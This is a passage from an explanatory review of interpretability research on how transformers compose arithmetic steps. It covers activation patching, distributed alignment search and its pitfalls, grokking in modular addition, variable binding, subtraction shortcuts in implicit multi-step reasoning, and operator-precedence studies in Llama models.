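The network depends most on the information that the output positions retrieve in layer 1. The probes recovered the quotients best from the state after layer 2, but they also did well on earlier states, so the timing alone doesn't show what information is retrieved in layer 1.

Patching can test whether the network uses a decoded result. For each problem that the network had solved, Darade and Thorat picked three donor problems whose answers differed from the original's. One donor changed only N, one only B and one only D. In the original run, they replaced only the keys and values that the output positions receive from the D token, using the donor's at every layer.

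Suppose the original input has N = 255, B = 12 and D = 1, so the answer is 9. A donor with N = 300 has a rounded quotient of 25 and the answer 1. If the route carries the quotient, the network should divide 25 by 12 and answer with the remainder, 1. A donor with D = 0 has the answer 3, and the network should switch to 3 if the route carries either the quotient or just the digit position.

| Donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
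|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries the requested digit position, D, and nothing about N or B that affects the answer. This rules out both forms of the quotient, which depend on all three numbers, and Bᴰ, which depends on B. When Darade and Thorat patched only layer 1, the network gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and kept the original answer in 25.11%, so other layers carry some of the information about D. A five-layer network showed the same pattern.

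They also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task on its own. The routes they kept, about a fifth of the candidates, still gave 93.40% accuracy. N, B and D travelled to the output positions mostly separately, and the search found no stable route that combined all three beforehand. Other routes might also work.

Darade and Thorat find that the quotients can be decoded at the D token, but that the route from that token does not carry them to the answer. The output positions receive N, B and D and must combine them. They could do this by computing Bᴰ, dividing, rounding and taking the remainder in the remaining layers. The experiments don't examine that computation, so they rule out one place for the intermediate steps but leave open whether the network composes elsewhere.

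### Brackets: which quantity the answer needs

A similar test uses sequences of brackets instead of arithmetic. In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences with at least 20 types of bracket. Their probes recovered the depth (the number of open brackets) and, less accurately, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. In the four harder versions of the task, the depth probe's R² ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

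Removing the depth direction from the hidden state had no effect on accuracy in these versions. In the basic version, removing two directions linked to distance also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 0.20. In the harder versions, blocking attention to the one matching open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position. The patching results were consistent with this. Restoring the correct hidden state before the second layer's attention repaired none of the errors, while restoring it just afterwards repaired all of them.

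Another test suggests that the network does use the decoded directions to find the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys that determine the second layer's attention weights, attention to that bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. They report no comparison with random directions for that test. The probes used hidden states from the final layer, where attention has already retrieved the matching bracket, so removing a direction there may come too late to have an effect.

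Singh (2026) got the opposite result for depth in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. Singh's one-layer transformer received several independent bracket sequences mixed together and had to list every symbol that could validly come next. Removing the direction a probe used for the depth of one bracket type reduced the proportion of error-free sequences to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh altered only the final hidden state, just before the output layer, so the experiment shows the output layer uses the direction, but not how the transformer computes depth.

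The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Singh's task, a closing bracket is valid only if a bracket of its type is open, so the network has to detect whether each depth is zero. In the task of Sharma and colleagues, the network has to output the right type of closing bracket, which the depth doesn't determine.

### Searching for the right directions

To swap only the sum, a researcher has to know which part of the hidden state holds it. A number rarely occupies a neuron of its own; the sums in Gemma, for example, lie along a set of directions. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments*, looks for such directions by training. If h is the state for the problem being answered and s the state from the other problem, the patched state is

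h′ = h + QQᵀ(s − h)

The k columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along these k directions and keeps the rest. The search starts with an arbitrary Q. It repeatedly swaps the part of h along Q's columns between pairs of problems, compares the network's answer with the candidate algorithm's prediction, and adjusts Q to reduce the error, while the network stays fixed. A high interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs suggests that the network uses these directions to represent the chosen intermediate result.

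*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method so that the search also chooses the number of directions, and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Given a price range and an amount, Alpaca had to answer yes if the amount was within the range and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task. The first checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, keeps the result as an intermediate value, and checks the upper limit in the final step. The second keeps the results of both checks. The third computes the midpoint of the range and measures how far the amount is from it, and the fourth stores the range as a single unit.

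When a problem requires two checks, copying the result of one check from another problem can produce an answer that is correct for neither problem, like the 28 above. For example, $9.00 passes the lower check for a range of $3.00 to $8.00 but fails the upper one, and $1.00 passes the upper check for a range of $4.00 to $9.00 but fails the lower one, so both answers are no. Copying the result of the upper check from the second problem into the first should change the first answer to yes.

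| Intermediate value | Best accuracy of swaps | Random directions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower check | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms match Alpaca about as well as its accuracy of 0.85 allows. The match can slightly exceed this limit if a swap happens to correct an error. The figures are the best over all the positions and layers Wu and colleagues tried, and over three training runs at each, so they are biased somewhat upward.

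The directions also worked on prompts that the search had not used. Wu and colleagues trained them on the range from $5.49 to $8.49, with an accuracy of 0.94, and got 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. When they added irrelevant text to the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no, accuracy was 0.83, close to Alpaca's own accuracy on those prompts. On an untrained model of the same design, the search reached an accuracy of up to 0.69, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (0.66), and fell to 0 on the new prompts.

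This is good evidence that a pretrained model can produce an intermediate value and then use it. But those values are yes-or-no results of comparisons, not numbers. Of the four intermediate values, only the midpoint requires arithmetic, and it fitted poorly. Alpaca may still compute it, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss a value stored in a highly non-linear form.

### Can the search create what it finds?

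The search looks for directions that make the algorithm's predictions come true, so it may find directions that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen. A hidden state with two numbers illustrates their argument. The first number is the sum, which no later layer uses. The second is always 0 in normal operation, but later layers would respond if it changed. The states for sums of 5 and 7 are therefore (5, 0) and (7, 0).

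Swapping only the first number doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping only the second, which is 0 in both states. Now suppose the search chooses the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. Replacing the component of (5, 0) along this direction with that of (7, 0) gives (6, 1). The second number is now 1, which never happens normally, and the output changes. With suitable later layers, it could change exactly as the algorithm predicts. The patch would then seem to show that the network uses the sum, when it had instead activated a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

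Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in language models. In one, a direction in an MLP seemed to carry information about the position of names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the MLP contributed very little to the task. They cite Wu and colleagues' search as an example of the kind that carries this risk, but they consider swaps in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues made theirs, less prone to the problem than swaps inside an MLP. They also describe a case in which further experiments confirmed that the network used the direction the search had found.

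Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search allows only linear changes of coordinates, a restriction the underlying theory doesn't require. They prove that if any invertible transformation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every network that solves it. A hidden state normally contains enough information to identify the whole input, so a flexible enough transformation can compute what the algorithm would do and map the hidden state to one that produces the right output. For (2+3)\*4, the transformation would do the addition, much as an overly powerful probe would.

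Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem with experiments on a task where the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With non-linear transformations, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. The non-linear match also failed when the test sentences used new names, which makes the transfer tests of Wu and colleagues more valuable than the 0.90 by itself.

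Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption, reporting that no pretrained large language model was then known to use a variable stored in a non-linear form. Even a variable stored linearly may need several directions at once.

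#### When some swaps work and others don't

Imperfect accuracy is also hard to interpret. If 70% of the swaps give the predicted answer, the algorithm may be mostly right, or it may be a misleading description of a different computation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) faced this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, with an arithmetic task close to the worked example above. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it learned to do so perfectly. They then searched each layer for the individual numbers X, Y and Z, the sum of each pair, and the total.

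Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap X, Y or Z individually, so the network had not yet merged them. By layer 11, only the total was left. If the network first computed X+Y and then added Z, swaps of X+Y and of Z should both work perfectly in at least one layer in between. They found no such layer. Swaps of X+Y worked better than swaps of the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 can attend to X but not yet to Z when it processes Y, but they still gave the predicted answer only some of the time. The change from separate numbers to the total was gradual.

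Swaps of the total worked at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. The total is the whole answer, so this hypothesis does not cover intermediate steps. For a swap to work, it is enough that the search finds directions carrying all the relevant information about the three numbers, and such directions can exist before any addition.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a single layer represents different quantities for different problems. They therefore assign each problem to whichever algorithm its swaps support, and assign the rest to the algorithm without intermediate steps. When they required at least 90% of the swaps to succeed, a combination of algorithms accounted for more problems in layer 7 than any single algorithm did. They grouped the problems by which swaps had worked, so part of the improvement may come from that selection.

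## Small models trained to compose arithmetic

Other researchers have trained networks much smaller than the 12-layer GPT-2 that Pîslar and colleagues studied, some with only one or two layers, so that they could follow the whole computation from input to answer. They also examined these networks during training to learn when a network stops relying on memorized answers and what its training problems must contain for it to compose.

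### Adding on a circle

Much of this work uses modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100+50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon got every training problem right, while its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

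The trained network treats each number as a point on a circle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, it gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Representations of this kind are known as Fourier features. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network does in its attention and MLP layers using two trigonometric identities:

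cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

For example, on a clock face, with a modulus of 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The cosine and sine of 210 degrees are −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 240 degrees are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. That point is at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which matches the remainder of 3 when 7 + 8 = 15 is divided by 12.

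One frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87. With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. If the clock also uses k = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees, the total for 3 is 2 and the totals for 2 and 4 fall to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then 1 and 5, which score 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these would give the correct answer a score of 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

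Nanda and colleagues identified this method from the network's parameters and then tested it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss, the penalty that training minimises. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The network therefore uses neither a table of sums nor column-by-column addition. It also doesn't represent the sum as a magnitude, so a linear probe could miss it.

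### Telling memory from rule during training

Accuracy on the training problems was 100% throughout the network's switch from memory to the rule, so it can't be used to tell when the switch happened. Nanda and colleagues therefore used the five frequencies to define two measures. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies from the output scores and measured the network's loss on its training problems. Removing them barely affects a memorized table, which is spread over all frequencies, but it stops the rule from working. For the restricted loss, they kept only the terms that the rule needs, so a low value means that the rule can solve the problems without the memorized table.

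| Phase | Passes through the training set | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network built most of the rule during the second phase, while it was still failing on unseen sums. Its accuracy on them jumped only in the third phase, when it discarded the memorized answers that had been interfering with the rule. A network that fails on unseen problems may therefore still have learned part of a rule. For thousands of training passes, this one relied on both memorized answers and a partly built rule.

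Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update. The rule needs smaller parameters than the memorized table, so weight decay favours the rule once both can answer the training problems. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, the loss fell on training and unseen sums at the same time. The two measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can't predict the jump in advance.

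Later work found similar features in other networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used a modulus of 97 and found that five frequencies made up 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's number vectors, compared with about 75% in networks without attention. It is less clear how similar the networks' underlying methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. However, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja et al. (2026) compared hundreds of trained circuits and found them similar.

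*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to discover Fourier features just because they can solve the task, and looks for the reason it does in the statistics of the training data. In the two-layer networks studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and on how well its phases are aligned.

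### Fetching an operand and then adding it

Modular addition alone can't show whether a network uses the result of one step in the next, because it is a single operation. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) adds a step before the addition. Each problem assigns numbers to some of 12 variables and then gives a sum to compute modulo 59, in which each operand is a number or a variable. For example, given c=1, f=17 and a=42, the network must find the value of f before it can compute f+19=36.

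The training set omitted about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form. If 1+3 was left out, the network also never saw c+3 with c=1, or 1+c with c=3. Certain variables never appeared as the first operand during training, and certain others never appeared as the second. The network had two layers with one attention head each, and no MLP in the first layer because the task didn't need one. After training, it got 99.4% of the held-out sums right, and 99.6% of the problems with variables in positions where it hadn't seen them before.

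The first figure needs a small qualification. As Exoo and colleagues describe the split, holding out 1+3 doesn't also hold out 3+1. About 70% of the held-out sums would then have appeared in training with the operands swapped. A lookup table that ignored operand order could answer those sums, but it could not reach 99.4%.

#### How the two steps connect

The network solves f+19 in three stages:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the name of each variable to the position of its number, so the vector at 17 also contains f, and the vector at 42 also contains a. At the equals sign, attention collects the two operands, f and 19.
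2. In the second layer, attention at the equals sign looks for numbers whose copied name matches an operand. The f there matches the f stored with 17, so attention retrieves 17. It retrieves 19 directly, because 19 is already a number.
3. The MLP receives the sum of the two retrieved vectors and turns it into 36.

Exoo and colleagues found that the vectors entering the MLP were nearly identical whether the operands were numbers or variables, as in 3+4 and b+d with b=3 and d=4. Probes could predict the answer from the vectors after the MLP but not from those before it. The MLP's neurons also respond to the operands in the sine-wave patterns known from earlier work on modular addition.

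In the most direct test, Exoo and colleagues ran the adding circuit on its own. They skipped the search for operands and gave the circuit the two number vectors, and it produced the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). The network therefore has a working adder that doesn't depend on where the operands come from, as the compositional strategy requires. A table of whole problems, by contrast, would need separate entries for 17+19 and for f+19 with f=17.

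This is still a limited form of composition. The value the network passes on, 17, is already in the prompt, so the network does not calculate it. With only one MLP, the network could hardly use the result of one addition in another. Exoo and colleagues base the detailed analysis on a single training run, although a second run had the same sharp rises in accuracy at different times.

#### How the network learned them

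The network learned the two steps separately. In the first 5,000 updates, it learned to add plain numbers. Its accuracy on problems with variables then rose abruptly between updates 5,300 and 5,400, as attention at the equals sign began to pick out both operands and match the variable names. Problems with variables in unfamiliar positions remained difficult until about update 16,000, mainly because the first layer attended too little to one variable in a position that training had excluded.

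Exoo and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this order. Once the adder works, attending to the number that belongs to the variable makes the correct answer more likely, while attending to any other number doesn't help on average. They prove that, in a simplified model, one training update therefore mainly strengthens attention between matching names. The proof assumes far more numbers and token positions than variables. The real network had 59 numbers, 16 positions and 12 variables, so the proof is better read as explaining the general mechanism.

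They also measured how much training data each step needs. To add unseen pairs of plain numbers, the network needed about 25% of all pairs in training. Because the MLP receives the same input for 1+3 and 3+1, those pairs cover about 44% of its distinct inputs. To solve problems with two variables, the network also needed practice combining the steps, which required such problems to be at least about 0.2 times as common in training as problems with two plain numbers. Both thresholds were measured after 30,000 updates, and grokking suggests that longer training might lower them.

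### Chains of steps in a fixed order

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can also use a value it has calculated in one step to calculate the next. Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. In a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d, the values are 5, 0 and 1, and the network has to give the value of c without first writing out a and d. The training problems had one to five steps. Lin and colleagues removed test problems that shared more than their first step with the beginning of a training problem, so that the network could not reuse a memorized partial result.

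When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network scored 100% on new problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never seen any that long. A lookup table of whole problems or five-step fragments can't explain these results.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to see how the network computed the answer. The states that mattered were at the end of each step, and later steps used later layers, as expected if each result feeds into the next.

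Lin and colleagues then checked what these states contain. In the problem a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d, the value of d is 15. One altered problem starts with a=4+1, d=a+10, which changes the numbers but keeps d at 15. Another starts with a=4+1, d=a+4, which changes d to 9. If the network passes on only the value of d, transplanting states from the first altered problem should stop affecting the answer once the network has computed d, while transplanting states from the second should continue to affect it. They observed this pattern. It also answers the objection that the states may hold only copied operands, because both altered problems change the operands but only the second changes d.

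Restricting attention gave consistent results. Each step is six tokens long, and the network could no longer solve the problems when each position could attend to only six tokens, including itself. Its accuracy recovered quickly when Lin and colleagues widened this window to include the result of the previous step.

The network has learned to calculate in sequence, but the fixed order makes the task easier. The variable in each step always comes from the step before, so the network can use the last result without tracking which variable it belongs to.

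### Shuffled steps and the subtraction shortcut

When Lin and colleagues trained the same design on problems with the steps in varying orders, it still solved two-step problems perfectly, but its accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems. The errors depended much more on how many steps subtracted a variable from a number, as in b=3−a, than on the order of the steps in the test problem.

The following table gives the accuracy by the number of steps that subtract a variable. Guessing would score about 4%.

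| Steps | Order in the test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Forward | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 3 | Reverse | 100% | 73% | 15% | – | – |
| 3 | Random | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 | Forward | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 4 | Reverse | 100% | 15% | 8% | 10% | – |
| 4 | Random | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| 5 | Forward | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | Reverse | 90% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
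| 5 | Random | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. In a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, the network can ignore the variables and add the signed numbers to get 6+2−3+4 = 9. Solving step by step gives the same answer, with a=8, b=5 and c=9. The order of the steps doesn't matter, because the signed numbers have the same total in any order.

Now change the second step to b=3−a. The value of b is 3−8 = −5, which is 18 modulo 23, so c is 4+18 = 22. Combining the numbers with their written signs gives 6+2+3+4 = 15. The minus sign now applies to everything inside a, so the correct calculation is 4+3−6−2 = −1, which is again 22. To get this right, the network has to compute a first, or at least work out that the signs of the 6 and the 2 have changed. (The 15 illustrates the shortcut and is not a recorded answer.)

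The shortcut works on unseen problems without computing the values of a and b, so it is neither lookup nor the compositional strategy. On problems that don't subtract a variable, it gives the same answers as step-by-step calculation, so a researcher who tested only those problems would see near-perfect scores and could easily conclude that the network was composing. Average scores don't show the pattern either. About 32% of five-step problems subtract no variable, and these supply roughly three quarters of the network's correct answers.

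Patching supports the explanation, though in a different network, a larger GPT-2 that Lin and colleagues had initialized with pretrained parameters. When no step subtracted a variable, only the states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer. When a step did subtract a variable, the state at that variable also affected the answer.

#### Larger models and more data

Lin and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor more data fixes the problem, but their figures suggest a somewhat milder conclusion. This table gives accuracy on five-step problems in random order, again by the number of steps that subtract a variable. A template is a problem with fixed numbers and operations but variable names that can change.

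| Model and training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| The same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

Combining the numbers with their written signs can't give 81% accuracy when three of the four later steps subtract a variable. These models must have learned something better than that shortcut, even if it was unreliable on the hardest problems, where all four later steps subtract a variable. Those problems were also rare in training. Each later step had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so all four did in only 0.4% of five-step templates, or about 100 of the original 25,000 and about 2,000 of the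 500,000.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the network learned to calculate step by step from the fixed-order data, which had the same proportions. With the shuffled data, the network also had to find each variable's value before using it.

#### The test on large language models

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Qwen2.5 (72B), and told them to answer without writing out the steps. They chose numbers that kept every result between 0 and 22, so the models did not need modular arithmetic. All four models became much less accurate as more steps subtracted a variable, while the order of the steps mattered less. GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

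Rewriting the equations as word problems about apples made little difference. With the steps in order, GPT-4o scored 94% with no subtracted variables, 47% with one and 28% with two. Claude scored 98%, 79% and 35%.

The shortcut would produce this pattern, but Lin and colleagues did not examine the hidden states of these models. A model that calculates step by step might also do worse on 3−a than on a−3, for example because it sometimes confuses the two. The comparison with nine-step problems makes this explanation less likely, since calculating nine steps in sequence gives far more opportunities for error.

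All four models date from 2024, and later ones can do considerably more without writing out their working. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019. The increase could come from better shortcuts as well as from longer chains of intermediate results.

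### What the training data must contain

Networks can learn each part of Lin and colleagues' shuffled task separately. The fixed-order network calculated in sequence, and other small transformers have learned to track variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as k=2, j=k and w=j. To find the value of w, the network has to follow up to four assignments and ignore unrelated ones, but it doesn't have to calculate anything. It reached over 99.9% accuracy on new programs.

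Wu, Geiger and Millière designed their data to make shortcuts fail. They included long chains of irrelevant assignments, so that the network could not just pick the number at the end of the longest chain, and they made all four chain lengths equally common. The network still began by learning to guess a number from the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time because long chains tended to start there. It later learned to follow the assignments, but patching showed that it kept using the early-line method when the answer was on the first line. It had built its general method on top of the shortcut, unlike Nanda and colleagues' network, which had discarded its memorized answers.

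#### Enough evidence that two parts are interchangeable

Training only on final answers gives a network no intermediate results, so it has to infer from the data that they exist. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, describe one way it could do so. Suppose the training data contains (7+5)/3 = 4 and (8+4)/3 = 4. This is evidence that 7+5 and 8+4 are interchangeable. If the data also contains (7+5)/2 = 6, the network can infer that (8+4)/2 = 6. This requires a shared representation of 7+5 and 8+4, but that representation doesn't have to encode that both equal 12.

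To study composition in isolation, Chang and colleagues replaced arithmetic with two random tables. The first turns two tokens into a hidden value, and the second turns that value and a third token into the answer. With 50 tokens, about 61,000 problems used only table entries seen in training. GPT-2 did not generalize to all of them until it had trained on about 20,000, and then its accuracy rose sharply. On problems that needed an unseen table entry, it did no better than guessing.

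The amount of data required grew roughly as n^2.26, where n is the number of tokens. Chang and colleagues prove that for a learner relying on interchangeable parts, the exponent must be between 2 and 2.5, depending on how many examples the learner requires before treating two parts as equivalent. The number of possible problems grows as n³, so the fraction of them required shrinks as n increases, but the number required still rises quickly. Making GPT-2 about 20 times larger did not change the exponent.

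Pairs of tokens with the same hidden value had similar vectors inside the network, and these vectors were more similar when the training data contained more evidence that the pairs were equivalent. The vectors did not necessarily align with any token's output vector, so the logit lens could miss them.

This way of learning fails when an operand is used twice. In (a+b)\*b, the network can't treat 7+5 and 8+4 as equivalent, because (7+5)\*5 is 60 and (8+4)\*4 is 48. It can still treat pairs as equivalent if they share both b and the sum, but in ordinary addition such pairs are identical. In the random-table version, different pairs can share both b and the hidden value, and GPT-2 formed a separate representation for each combination of the two. After 36,000 passes through nearly all the possible problems, it reached 96% accuracy without a common representation of the hidden value. Training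 it to write out that value helped only partly. Real arithmetic has regularities that random tables lack, so a network might avoid this problem by learning addition itself, as Nanda and colleagues' network did.

#### Correlations that make the parts learnable

The training data also affects which parts a network learns first, and the order may not match the steps of the calculation. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers from 0 to 999. The transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, the reverse of column addition, even when they had to output the units digit first.

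Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the data. Larger leading digits in the inputs make a larger leading digit in the answer more likely, so the network can start learning that digit from any single input number. The units digit of the answer is uncorrelated with any single input digit. The lower digits become easier to predict once the network has some representation of the carry into the column above. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the network failed to learn the lower digits at all, even though the rule for those digits had not changed.

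#### Combinations that are really new

A training set can also make composition look easier than it is. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, point out that different sequences of operations can compute the same function. For example, "add 3, then subtract 1" and "subtract 1, then add 3" both give x+2. A network trained on the first sequence and tested on the second can succeed by recognising x+2, without carrying out either step.

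Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Networks trained only on final outputs appeared to generalize to new sequences when some of these were equivalent to training sequences, but accuracy fell to nearly zero without this overlap. Accuracy was also lower when an operation's position or neighbours had been less common in training, including for networks trained on intermediate outputs. Exoo and colleagues' network handled variables in new positions, but its training data had included other variables in those positions, so it only had to extend the same search to one more name.

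Lin and colleagues' fixed-order task has such overlaps. For a chain of any length, the answer is m+x or m−x, where x is the value of the first step and m is a number from 0 to 22. Even a seven-step problem therefore reduces to one of 46 functions, all of which shorter problems can produce. This makes the high scores on longer chains weaker evidence of composition than they seem. The main evidence that the network calculates each value in turn comes from the patching experiments.

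## How pretrained language models evaluate three-number expressions

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from general text, so researchers can't control which problems the models have seen. The smallest problems with an intermediate result have three numbers, such as 2+3\*3, where a compositional solver first gets 9 and then 11. Two studies from autumn 2025 examined how Llama models answer such problems without writing out steps. One found the intermediate result inside the model for most of the expressions it solved. The other concluded that the model answers A+B+C without computing A+B at an earlier token. The findings concern different kinds of expression, and both fit a model that gathers all the numbers at the last token and combines them there.

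### Intermediate results in Llama 3.2 (3B)

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 (3B) on 8,547 expressions, each containing three digits between 1 and 9. Each expression combined an addition or subtraction with a multiplication or division, with or without brackets, and every step gave a whole number. The model answered 4,401 correctly.

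They applied the logit lens to the solved expressions, looking for the intermediate result as a numeral or a word ("9" or "nine"). It was the top token in some layer for 2,799 expressions, or 63.6%. It appeared in layers 16 to 27, most often around layers 18 and 19, and reached the top only after a layer's MLP had added its output. This is consistent with the MLPs doing the calculation. They do not name the token position they examined, but their published example follows the model's prediction layer by layer up to the final answer, which implies the last token.

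The 63.6% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the intermediate result is often a number that the lens might show anyway. It equals the final answer in 670 of the 8,547 expressions, as in (3+4)\*1, and one of the three digits in another 2,013, as in 2+3\*1. These cases make up 31% of the expressions, and their share among the solved ones may be higher, since multiplying by 1 is easy. The count probably includes such cases. Layer 27 is the model's last layer, where the top token for a solved problem is the answer, so an intermediate result can rank first there only if it equals the answer.

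A linear probe predicted the intermediate result with a high R² from just after the first layer, long before the lens showed it. The probe could be relying on copied digits rather than a computed result, because one layer of attention is enough to gather the digits. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't report control probes using the raw digits, random labels or an untrained network, so the R² doesn't show when the model does the calculation.

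They also set attention's output to zero in one layer at a time. This made 95.7% of the answers wrong in layer 0 and 42.2% in layer 1, but had little effect in layers after 19. Some of these ablations also made the intermediate result appear less often, which shows that the model needs attention to reach that result, but not what information attention carries.

### Which operation comes first

To get 11 for 2+3\*3, the model has to treat the multiplication differently from the addition. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states at the operators to predict whether each operation comes first or second in the calculation. After the attention step of layer 0, the probe was right on every test case.

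That score is less impressive than it looks. A decoder's hidden state depends only on the tokens so far, so at the multiplication sign it is the same in 2\*3+4 as in 2\*(3+4). The multiplication is done first in one and second in the other, so no probe could label both correctly from that state. A perfect score implies either that the test set contained no such pairs or that the tokenizer merged the sign with the bracket after it, which would reveal the order. The paper illustrates the task with (2+3)\*4 and (2\*3)+4. In both, the left operator is applied first, so a probe could label them correctly from the operator's position alone.

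An intervention provides more direct evidence. For 3+4\*5, the correct answer is 23, and working from left to right would give 35. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues swapped single entries between the layer-0 vectors of "+" and "\*" and recorded how much each swap raised the score of "35". They then swapped the most effective entries together, adding one at a time, until "35" became the top token or they ran out of entries. If this only exchanged the two operators, the model should compute 3\*4+5 and answer 17, so an answer of 35 suggests that the swap changed the grouping.

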